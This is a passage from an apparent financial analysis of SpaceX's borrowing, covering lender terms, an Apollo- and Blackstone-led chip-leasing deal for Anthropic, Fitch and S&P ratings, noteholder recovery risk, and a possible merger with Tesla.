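These loans differ in size and terms, but their order shows that lenders trusted SpaceX far more than they trusted a young developer, and less than they trusted Meta's promise to pay. Musk and Hoffman can both be right, because SpaceX could borrow money that weaker companies could not, but it paid much more to borrow than it had in June.

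Musk's statement goes too far if it means that other AI companies were shut out. Miller reports that Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, led a $36 billion deal that summer, backed by the chipmaker Broadcom, to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The deal also matters to SpaceX's lenders because the more chips Anthropic can lease for itself, the less it needs to rent from SpaceX.

### The rating and a possible merger with Tesla

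Moadel reported that Fitch kept SpaceX at BBB+ after the October announcement because the agency's forecasts already included the new computing capacity. Fitch made that decision before the financed amount rose to $43.6 billion, but the extra $3.6 billion is unlikely to change its opinion. The lease also fits S&P's forecast, since S&P could not have reached $132 billion without assuming several deals of this size.

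An unchanged rating therefore means that SpaceX is borrowing roughly as Fitch expected. It is less reassuring about how much noteholders would recover in a default. Rating agencies sometimes rate a company's unsecured bonds lower than the company itself when much of its debt has a prior claim on its assets. Such a downgrade could reduce the value of the June notes even if the agencies thought SpaceX was no more likely to default.

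A merger may bring the next large change to SpaceX's debts. In its third-quarter filing, SpaceX lists "the evaluation of a potential combination with Tesla" among its uncertainties and warns that the talks may not continue or lead to an agreement. Tesla has the weaker credit rating, but the effect on noteholders would depend on how the combined company paid for the merger and how much it then invested. The indenture would allow a merger as long as the surviving company took on the notes, and no covenant would require SpaceX to buy them back.
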